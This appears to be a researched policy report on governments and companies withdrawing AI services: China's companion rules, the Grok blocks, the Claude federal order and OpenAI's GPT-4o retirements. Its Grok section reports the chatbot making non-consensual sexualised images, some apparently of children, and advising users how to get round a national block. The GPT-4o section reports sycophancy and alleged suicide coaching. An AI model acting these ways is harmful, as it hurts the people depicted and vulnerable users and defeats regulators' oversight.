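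Smaller models need much less hardware. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Mac Studios, expensive desktop computers that anyone can order from Apple, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the leader on a widely used index. Someone who wants company might mind that gap much less than a programmer would.

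Setting up an open model also takes work. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 23% of developers named the complexity of deploying and hosting open models as a challenge, and 24% named maintenance. Open models reached use in products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. If professionals find this difficult, most of Replika's users would too, although free programs now make it fairly simple to run a small model on a laptop.

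A third-party host removes most of these difficulties. It runs the open-weight model on its own computers and charges for access, so the customer needs neither the hardware nor the skill. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. But customers who use a host are relying on a hosted service again, so the government has someone to send an order to.

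### The warning about Chinese models

People at American companies who depend on an open-weight model may not know that they are using one. On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), an article for The Record, summarises their warning that if these models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

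The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen think models will be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies use.

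Bot Mutiny's best example of a product built on another company's model is Cursor, a popular programming tool. Its maker, Anysphere, built the tool's main model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot. The paper notes that this became public only after an independent developer identified the original. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. The paper also found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year.

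Startups are turning to open-weight models largely because they are cheaper. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, was losing money on every sale by June 2026 because of what it paid for models. Its margin turned positive after it built a model on Kimi K3. An order to remove that model would affect Harvey's whole business.

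The evidence that removal would take "years" is weaker than the evidence that the models are widely used. The figures of years and billions come from the history of Huawei's equipment. The foreword says only that replacing the models "can take months of work". DoorDash, which had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, told the committees that it might need up to six months to replace a model embedded in a larger system, but could move most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash has an interest in sounding flexible, and it knows which models it has. A company that buys software through a chain of suppliers may not know which models the software contains. If removal did take years, most of that time would probably be spent finding the models.

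The chairmen make twelve recommendations, several of which address this problem. They want a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They would bar federal agencies, and contractors doing federal work, from using Chinese models except under a limited waiver, and would keep the models out of the riskiest functions of critical infrastructure. They also call for systematic testing of Chinese models and an American programme to develop open-weight alternatives. Developing alternatives matters most for displacement, because a company with a cheap, legal substitute has less reason to hide which model it is running.

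The chairmen do not propose taking the models away from private individuals. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Would removing the easy routes be enough?

Many people won't go to much trouble for a chatbot. They open the app that came up first in a search, and if it disappears they open the next one. On this view, it matters very little that some hobbyists still have a model on their hard drives. A government could end most use of the model by getting app stores, large download sites and cloud hosts to drop it, and companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash would comply with an order because they have too much to lose. Britain's blocking of 53 piracy sites worked in roughly this way, although any determined user could get around it.

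This argument is fairly strong for companions, where the main harm falls on the user. Suppose that after a thorough removal, only 3% of a companion's users ran a model at home, and that it did them four times as much harm as the companion had. The harm to them would equal 12% of the original total. The removal would therefore have prevented most of the harm, unless the other 97% also found bad substitutes.

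Withdrawing a downloadable model is much less effective when its users harm other people. One person with a downloaded image model can make fake nudes of everyone in a school, and one criminal with a hacking model can attack thousands of companies. The people who take the trouble to keep such a model are also likely to be those who most want to misuse it, so removing 97% of users might leave most of the harm in place.

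Easy access can also return if someone abroad puts a downloaded model behind a simple website, as the operators of nudify tools do, so that customers need no skill. To prevent this, governments would have to keep closing these sites faster than new ones attract users.

The Civitai case could help to settle the disagreement if somebody collected data on downloads and victims' reports. Before the ban, people downloaded models of real people about 500,000 times a month on average. Hugging Face publishes recent download counts for the models it hosts. If the archived models now attracted 20,000 downloads a month, ending convenient access would have removed most of the demand, but at 400,000 it would have achieved very little. Download counts don't measure the use of copies people already had, so a researcher would also need to know whether victims reported fewer fake images after May 2025.

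The most useful evidence on AI companions would come from following the same users for at least six months after a service closed, as Danaher and colleagues did with users of piracy sites. The study would have to record whether users installed software to run models at home, which a count of website visits would miss. For businesses, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work would provide a test. If auditors were still finding undeclared models in contractors' software two years later, that would support the chairmen's warning that removal could take years.

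## What happened when governments ordered popular AI services off?

China's first national rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. By the end of that day, the operators of the country's two most popular chatbots had shut down all user-created characters. This was probably the largest withdrawal of AI companions so far, but the rules did not require most of it.

### What China's rules forbid

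China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced the rules with four other government departments on 10 April (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). A Tokyo law firm, シティユーワ法律事務所, translated the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and way of talking in order to keep up an emotional relationship with users in China. Customer service, question answering, office assistants, teaching and research tools are exempt if they involve no sustained emotional interaction.

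Article 8 prohibits providers from pandering to users to the point of causing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging users' real relationships. It also prohibits manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Under Article 10, providers may not make replacing social contact or fostering dependence a goal of the service.

The limits for minors are stricter. Article 14 prohibits offering them virtual partners or virtual relatives, and a child under 14 needs a parent's consent to use any other humanlike service. Providers also have to find out which users are minors and switch them to a restricted mode.

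Most of the other duties apply to users of every age. The provider must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without trying to prolong the conversation. If a user seems about to attempt suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A service with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must file a safety assessment, and app stores must check the filing.

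The rules partially ban AI companions for minors and set design requirements for everyone else. No article prohibits companions for adults, and Article 6 encourages providers to develop companionship for the elderly. ByteDance, which makes the chatbot Doubao, could lawfully have kept offering a virtual boyfriend to a thirty-year-old if it met the other conditions.

Those requirements are hard to apply. A good AI companion remembers what its user said, sympathises and is always available, but these qualities also make people depend on it. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that providers must judge for themselves what counts as sustained emotional interaction, and that the required safety assessment does not score dependence separately.

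The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the normal maximum at about $15,000, or $30,000 if a violation harms someone's life or health. But the authorities can also make a provider stop registering new users or close the service, which would matter far more to a company of ByteDance's size.

### What the companies removed

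Tencent acted first, removing user-built characters from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. On 4 July, Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that theirs would stop working on 15 July, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao and Alibaba’s Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026). Their users had at most eleven days' notice. The rules require providers to give notice before ending a service but do not set a minimum period.

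Chinese companies call these characters "agents". According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), the companies removed characters for role-playing, language practice and writing scenes, but not agents that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking.

According to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*, Qwen disabled its humanlike and user-made characters on 10 July and its other agents on 15 July, and users lost their old conversations at shutdown. Doubao's characters also stopped on 15 July, but people could read and copy their conversations until 15 October. However, TechNode reported that Qwen, as well as Doubao, would keep conversations viewable for a while.

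ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Users could enter a character's name and description again there, but they could not transfer the memory of past conversations, so moving was harder than some reports of a three-month transfer period suggest. Doubao also had no button for exporting everything. One person who had used it for more than a year expected to have to select tens of thousands of messages by hand, according to *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

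Article 16 of the rules requires providers to let users copy their chat records, so The Next Web seems to be mistaken when it writes that users have no right to take their data with them. But Article 16 does not require a convenient format or give users a right to move a character to another service.

### Why did they go further than the rules?

*Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao told users it was making a "product adjustment". A ByteDance employee said in the article on 虎嗅网 that the new rules were the direct cause, because Doubao could not check the huge number of characters its users had made. The employee added that even exempt characters were a risk. Some users had turned a character meant for practising spoken English into a romantic partner, so Doubao could not safely keep the language tutors and remove only the romantic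 characters.

A lawyer quoted in the same article, He Qianggao, thinks putting companions in a separate app is the cleanest way to comply. A company can then apply the strict rules to the companion app and not to a general assistant that people mostly use for homework and recipes.

Money probably mattered too. Users could talk to Doubao's characters for free, and voice and images had made those conversations much more expensive to run. Liu Dingding, an internet analyst, told Ma and Zhang that the companies may have wanted to spend less on features with little commercial future.

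MiniMax, which runs a rival companion app called Xingye, said it had a plan for complying and expected no major changes. It had a strong reason to find a way because companions are Xingye's main product, whereas Doubao offered them as a free extra that could get the whole app into trouble. A vague rule can therefore lead a large general-purpose service to drop a feature that specialised apps keep.

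This approach required very little effort from the Chinese government because a few large companies did the work, but the government had little control over how much those companies removed.

### How many people lost a companion?

Nobody outside the companies knows how many Doubao and Qwen users had made characters. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026 and Qwen had 167 million, according to 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026), which cites the research firm QuestMobile. Most of these users may never have made a character.

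The only published count of characters is from May 2024, when Doubao had 26 million monthly users and more than 8 million characters (Sixth Tone, *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026). Scaling this up to 382 million users, which gives about 118 million characters, would mean little because some people made several characters, others made one and forgot it, and many characters were tutors or writing aids. Just Security's reference to "millions of users" who had built relationships with characters is plausible, but no published figure confirms it.

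### How users responded

ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a flood of complaints on social media. Some users uninstalled the apps in protest, and others organised a campaign to phone the authorities and the companies. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Just Security, however, mentions parents who were relieved because their young children had been using companions heavily.

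Many users tried to rebuild their characters elsewhere but found that the voice, reasoning and memory were all different, according to 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026). A character's behaviour depends on the underlying model, the hidden instructions and how the system retrieves memories, so the same name and description can produce a noticeably different companion.

A woman surnamed Chen told Sixth Tone that she had modelled a Doubao character on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. After the shutdown she joined a users' rights group, tried Maoxiang, and paid for a new version on another platform, but neither replacement felt the same. She said she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the feature back, but also that the conversations had become an addiction and made her cling to the past instead of moving on. Her account supports both the regulators' concern about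 dependence and the users' complaint about how the companies handled the shutdown.

The ban for minors also affects people who feel that companions help them. 虎嗅网 describes a pupil about to start her last year of secondary school, whose classmates had insulted her because of a leg condition. For more than 200 days, she had talked to a character based on a favourite singer, which she had instructed "don't look down on me".

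### Official reasons and users' suspicions

The official aim was to curb emotional dependence on AI companions, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, said in Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) that people who rely on such services may get worse at resolving conflicts and forming deep relationships. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press also mentioned suicides in the United States by young people who had used companion chatbots.

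Many users suspect the government had another motive. China's population is shrinking and the government wants people to have more children, so some women believe it removed their AI boyfriends to push them towards real relationships. Song Wenxin, a designer in Chengdu, told the Associated Press that any app so engaging that it keeps women from giving birth "gets banned".

The rules do not fit very well with the theory that the government mainly wanted to raise the birth rate. They ban virtual relatives for children but let adults have virtual partners, which such a government would have had more reason to ban. Officials may still have had the birth rate in mind, particularly when they wrote about protecting real relationships. Users also cannot easily tell a government ban from a company's cautious reading of a government rule, since they lose the virtual boyfriend in both cases.

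### Where did the users go?

Figures from after the shutdown show no sign that people left Doubao in large numbers. QuestMobile's count of its monthly users rose from 382 million to 419 million in September, according to *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026). Qwen fell by about 5%, to 158 million, but so did DeepSeek, which was not among the apps that reportedly removed characters. *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026) cites another tracker, which recorded falls of 15% for Qwen and 16% for DeepSeek in July alone, while Doubao was flat. Losing its characters is therefore probably not the main reason for Qwen's decline.

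These totals are too large to show what companion users did. If two million people had deleted Doubao in protest, its monthly total would have fallen by only about half a percent, and normal growth would have hidden the drop.

Maoxiang's figures are more useful because the app is small. If even 1% of Doubao's users had moved there, those 3.8 million people would have nearly doubled the roughly 3.9 million monthly users that The Next Web reports for June. But *字节最没存在感APP，年轻人抢着充钱* (虎嗅网, 20 October 2026) describes Maoxiang's monthly users as roughly stable over the past year. It relies on a different tracker, which usually puts them at between one and two million. A few hundred thousand people could have arrived without changing that description, but several million probably did not.

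According to Sixth Tone's July article, the operators of other chatbots also reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began checking users' identities, though the article gives no numbers. Smaller companion apps kept running, and new ones appeared. On 13 July the games company miHoYo released an AI companion, a fictional piano student in Shanghai, and people downloaded it more than 100,000 times within a day.

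We don't know how many people stopped using AI companions, how many switched to another service, or whether they are better off. The Next Web cites a survey of 612 companion users in mainland China in which those more attached to an AI tended to be less lonely, but participants answered only once, so the survey cannot show how losing a companion affected them.

It is also unclear whether Maoxiang is safer for them. It earns money from attachment in a way that Doubao's free characters did not. Users pay to read a character's diary or to turn their conversations into a novel, usually about one yuan (14 US cents) at a time. One woman in the October article said she had spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months. She was unhappy with the app but could not bear to leave her favourite characters.

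However, Maoxiang's free version may limit use more than the rules do. A former Doubao user gave up on Maoxiang partly because her "energy" ran out every 15 to 20 minutes, and she then had to wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe for 25 yuan a month. For someone unwilling to pay, this is much stricter than the rules' reminder every two hours.

The protection of minors is also uncertain. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated the day the rules took effect, says only that the company "may" require proof of age. In the restricted mode, children can talk only to three teacher characters and a homework helper, but they can avoid this mode by registering with an adult's phone or identity number.

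Some users may move to foreign services. Latham & Watkins think the rules probably do not apply to foreign providers. One of the Maoxiang users in the October article has switched to Google's Gemini, which Google does not officially offer in mainland China, though she left because Maoxiang's writing had become dull, not because of any rule.

China's earlier experience suggests that demand for AI companions persists after an app is withdrawn. In April 2023 MiniMax removed its companion app Glow from several app stores because of pornographic content. Its product manager said that 80% of users had sexual or suggestive conversations with the companions they created. By December 2025 Xingye, another MiniMax companion app, had 4.6 million monthly users.

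### The Grok blocks

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had a narrower complaint about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around New Year 2026, users of Musk's social network X found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and the result would appear publicly under her post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

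Most of the people harmed were not using the service, so governments did not have to decide, as they do with AI companions, whether to let adults choose a risk for themselves.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines in the middle of the month. The blocks were easy to get around, and they were weakest on X, where most of the abuse was taking place. Grok has its own website and app, but it is also part of X, which stayed available. The Guardian found that Grok's account on X was still answering people in Indonesia and Malaysia. One reply called the Malaysian block "pretty lightweight" and suggested using a VPN or changing the settings a device uses to look up web addresses.

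X had already started to change Grok. On 9 January it limited image requests on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would stop users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal.

The governments ended their blocks fairly quickly. The Philippines announced on 21 January that it would restore access, after xAI promised to remove the image tools that had caused concern. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January. Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing its new measures. Indonesia warned that it would block Grok again if it found further violations.

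The safeguards worked only partly. Reuters asked nine reporters in the United States and Britain to test Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They requested sexualised or humiliating versions, and often told Grok that the person in the picture had not agreed. In mid-January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. At the end of the month, after the Philippines and Malaysia had accepted xAI's assurances, it complied with 29 of 43. Rival chatbots refused the same requests. However, Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such images than before.

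These tests did not take place in Southeast Asia, where X may have applied stricter limits. But they suggest the company mainly fixed Grok's publicly visible output. Someone using Grok in private could still often make a humiliating picture of a colleague and share it elsewhere.

It is also unclear how much the blocks contributed to even this improvement. Britain's Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January, the day of X's main announcement. X had more to lose in Britain and California than in the countries that ordered the blocks. The blocks may have added to the pressure by showing that governments would act within days, but X would probably have changed something without them.

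A short block can work as a bargaining tool if the company wants the market back and can remove the harmful function without ruining the product, as was true of Grok. The weak point was verifying that the function had been removed. A government has most of its leverage just before it restores access, and that would have been the time to have independent testers repeat the requests that caused the trouble. Italy had at least set its conditions before ChatGPT returned, although the notices and opt-outs it required are easier to check than an image generator.

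### The order to remove Claude from US agencies

In February 2026 the US government ordered its own agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude. It did not claim that Claude harmed its users, but the case still shows how much time a large organisation expects to need when it loses a model built into its work.

The dispute was about contract terms. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was running on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials said they did not intend to do anything illegal and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates.

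On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage.

Some agencies switched in days. The State Department, for example, moved its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model, and its staff could keep using the same chat window.

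Removing AI from military systems was more difficult. CBS News reported in March that a Pentagon memo gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, with possible exemptions for critical operations that had no workable alternative. When a model is part of a larger system, engineers have to rewrite its instructions, test the new model on the same tasks, and get security approval again. DoorDash's estimate for replacing an embedded Chinese model was also close to 180 days.

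On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the president's order and Hegseth's designation. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different procurement law, so the Pentagon could keep excluding the company while that case went on.

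These rulings came four to six weeks into the phase-out, so the six months is officials' estimate of how long replacement takes, not a measurement. Even so, the Pentagon got six months despite having engineers and a choice of rival suppliers, while Doubao's users got eleven days and then three months to copy out their conversations.

### How the cases compare

| | China's companions | Grok | Claude in US agencies |
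|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Reduce emotional dependence and keep minors away from virtual partners | Stop sexualised images of real people | End reliance on a supplier whose terms the Pentagon rejected |
| **Coverage** | User-made characters in the largest general chatbots; companion apps stayed open to adults | Three countries; Grok on X stayed reachable in at least two | Federal agencies; the public kept access |
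| **Duration** | No announced end | About one to three weeks | Up to six months to comply; a court suspended the main order after four weeks |
| **Result** | The characters are gone, but nobody has counted where users went | Fewer such images on X, but private requests often still worked | Simple chatbots replaced within days; embedded systems expected to take months |

Grok returned and Doubao's characters have not, largely because the harms were different. xAI could promise to remove one function and keep almost everything else that people used Grok for. ByteDance could not do the same, because users became dependent on Doubao's characters for the same reasons they liked them. A government that objects to attachment itself can bargain for little beyond limits on users' ages, conversation time and spending.

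All three orders relied on large companies or agencies that could not easily hide, and in each case something changed within days. It is much less clear what happened outside those organisations. China's regulators have the best chance of finding out, because companion apps above the size threshold must report how many users they have, how old those users are and how long they spend on the app. If the reports for 2026 show that Maoxiang, Xingye and their smaller rivals gained only a few hundred thousand users between them, most of the people who lost a character on Doubao or Qwen probably did not replace it on another companion app in China.

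## What happened when companies took popular AI models away from their users?

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. OpenAI removed it when its successor was ready, brought it back within days after protests, and removed it again in February 2026. No government ordered OpenAI to withdraw it.

GPT-4o was unusually warm and agreeable, partly because of how OpenAI trained it. According to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima, researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on their preferences. People often prefer answers that flatter them. In April 2025, one update made GPT-4o so flattering that users baited it into absurd compliments, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

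### The first removal

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Each ChatGPT account lost GPT-4o and seven other models when it received GPT-5, and its old conversations reopened in the new model. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's release notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* and points out that users got no notice period. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that connects other programs to its models.

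The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. On 12 August he announced that all paying users could select it again and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get it back. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* objected that this abandoned many vulnerable users.

OpenAI may have restored GPT-4o because it feared losing subscribers. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes one who had already cancelled. But the lost revenue would probably have been modest. If 500,000 subscribers had left over GPT-4o, OpenAI would have lost about $120 million a year, when its revenue already ran to billions. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports Altman's statement that API revenue had roughly doubled in the 48 hours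 after GPT-5's launch, but that revenue comes from developers, so it is weak evidence about cancellations.

The users also had a good argument. The subscriber who cancelled had used different models for writing, logic and research, and lost all of them overnight. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Altman admitted that the replacement, GPT-5, had seemed "way dumber" on launch day because the system for choosing between its versions had broken. Daring Fireball had little sympathy for people who loved GPT-4o, but agreed that paying customers could reasonably expect some warning, though not that the old model would stay forever.

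OpenAI restored o3 and GPT-4.1 as well as GPT-4o, though the first two had no comparable emotional following. This suggests that complaints about disrupted work influenced the decision. The lack of notice probably explains why Altman called the removal a mistake, but free users had received no warning either, and they didn't get the old models back. OpenAI probably limited the models to paying users because they cost money to run.

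### The second removal

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had previously restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, and preferred its conversational warmth. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities and more settings for tone, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

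The announcement gave no safety reason, but people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that officials had said in internal meetings they were removing GPT-4o partly because they found it hard to contain its potential for harm. Altman had said publicly in October that the model was harming some users. In early February a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. One of the mothers suing alleges that GPT-4o coached her son towards suicide.

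The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots and says most involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model on the most popular chatbot for 451 days, so we would expect it to appear in most such cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals.

The 0.1% figure is also hard to interpret. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that it represented about 100,000 people, while the Wall Street Journal thought it could be hundreds of thousands. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, and they had to find it in a submenu for every new chat. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

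This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, although the protest was larger. More than 20,000 people signed petitions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) counted posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and found the most activity around the final retirement.

Several things had changed since August. Users had 15 days' notice, and most had had time to settle into the successor models. Only one user in 1,000 chose the model on a given day, whereas in August OpenAI had removed everyone's default. The lawsuits had also made keeping the model riskier. We cannot tell which of these mattered most, but the number of angry posts clearly did not decide the outcome.

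Whether 15 days was "plenty of notice" is debatable. OpenAI later gave 30 days' notice to users of GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice to users of o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

The withdrawal also left some access in place. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the API still offered a version of it, which some users tried to use to rebuild their companions. But Wu notes that the API version matching the one in ChatGPT disappeared on 17 February, which left an older version from November 2024. Because GPT-4o was a hosted service, nobody outside OpenAI had a copy to run.

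### What did the protesters want?

Many protesters had lost a tool they used for work, many others something they regarded as a friend, and some were mainly angry that nobody had given them a choice. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, tried to separate these complaints. Two researchers read 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks, 27% described emotional attachment, and 6% described both. More than half did not fit any of the study's categories.

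Lai then searched the posts for particular words and phrases. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", about half used the language of rights. Lai suggests that forcing people to switch turned private complaints into a collective demand.

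That is plausible, but the study cannot show it. Thirty-one posts are very few, and the whole sample came from only 381 accounts. People who write "forced" may also just be more inclined to write about rights.

Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as the disputed one, sorted them into categories. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could be counted under two reasons.

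Among posts that made demands, the most common demand was for OpenAI to explain and answer for its decisions (46%), followed by continued access to GPT-4o (42%). Fewer than 4% contained demands for long-term preservation, which included calls for OpenAI to publish the model's weights. Publishing them would have made any later withdrawal impossible.

These percentages are provisional because Wu has checked the sorting of reasons on only 200 posts, with one human reader, and has not yet checked the sorting of demands in the same way. Only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives, but people who had switched happily had probably stopped posting.

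Attachment also seems to vary with language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 58 of 74 Japanese posts (78%) but only 29 of 76 English ones (38%). English speakers made more jokes and insulted OpenAI more often. Naito attributes the difference to a stronger tendency among Japanese people to see themselves through their relationships. But more than 90% of the posts came from X, so the difference could also reflect which speakers of each language post there. Lai's figure for English posts was 27%, which suggests that the percentages depend on what a researcher counts as attachment.

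### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Protesters often called GPT-4o's successors cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about problems such as grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They ran each script five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, producing 2,100 replies. A scoring tool based on a language model then rated every reply from 1 to 10 on six measures.

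The average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, differences small enough to be due to chance. The models differed more in how they handled danger. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in that conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

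Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misdiagnosed what they had lost, but this goes further than their evidence. The scoring tool belongs to the first author's company, and no human clinicians checked its ratings. GPT-5-mini was also smaller than the models OpenAI offered its subscribers. The test used scripts, so it could not measure the shared jokes and habits that people had built up with GPT-4o over months. A user could be right that the new model felt worse to talk to even if both models deserved a 9 for empathy.

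The results on crises matter more for judging whether the withdrawal did any good. If they hold for real conversations, a suicidal user who moved from GPT-4o to a newer model would probably be safer, so the relative harm of the substitute would be below 1 for that person. It might be above 1 for someone asking about panic attacks, because GPT-5-mini scored two points lower than GPT-4o for safe advice in that script. OpenAI also ran the substitute and could try to fix such problems, an advantage that a government closing a service usually lacks.

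### Replika in 2023

Luka had met similar resistance three years earlier. In February 2023, the month of Italy's order against Replika, Luka removed erotic role-play from the app. Users kept their companions, with the same names and faces, but could no longer have sexual conversations with them.

Many users felt that someone they knew had been replaced. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School and elsewhere found that the more users felt their companion's identity had changed, the more they mourned the original and the less they valued the new version. Keeman and Keeman, summarising the Harvard research, report that about 37% of the users described their Replika as a partner. Users rated the relationship as more satisfying than most of their human ones, and rated only close family higher.

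This helps explain why access to a better model did not satisfy everyone who lost GPT-4o. One user in Lai's sample, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Users of China's Doubao had the same trouble rebuilding their characters in other apps.

How people think about a companion may also affect whether they move to another service after losing it. Lai cites research by Jaime Banks on the closure of Soulmate, another companion app. Some users tried to recreate their companions on a different service, while others felt that the companion had died with the app. Lai found few #keep4o posts about switching services and suggests that many users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model.

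Users who mainly want fewer restrictions have more reason to switch services. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about AI romance, found that people who complained about tighter rules on Replika and Character.AI often asked for or recommended platforms with looser moderation. It did not measure how many people followed these recommendations.

In March 2023 Luka restored erotic role-play, but only for people who had joined before February. The compromise was sensible in that it gave existing users back what they had lost while preventing new users from becoming attached to the feature. But it also let anyone the feature was already harming continue to use it.

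### Character.AI's limit for minors

Character.AI, a site with more than 10 million user-made characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, according to Nolan (2025) in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The company, which several lawsuits had accused of endangering children, did not reverse its decision. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that until the cut-off, teenagers could chat for two hours a day at first and then for less.

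Character.AI offered teenagers other uses for the characters, such as making videos and stories, and let them reread old chats. However, its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, acknowledged that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on these features, according to Techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. A teenager who came to talk to a character might not find making a video of it much of a substitute.

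Some teenagers took the loss badly. "I cried over it for days," one wrote in a Reddit post quoted in Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. Another said the app was a comfort when friends and a therapist were unavailable, according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*.

Some of the young people quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, wanted companies to block sexual material and set sensible limits but leave emotional and creative uses alone. One said a companion app had helped them manage their mental health until an age restriction shut them out.

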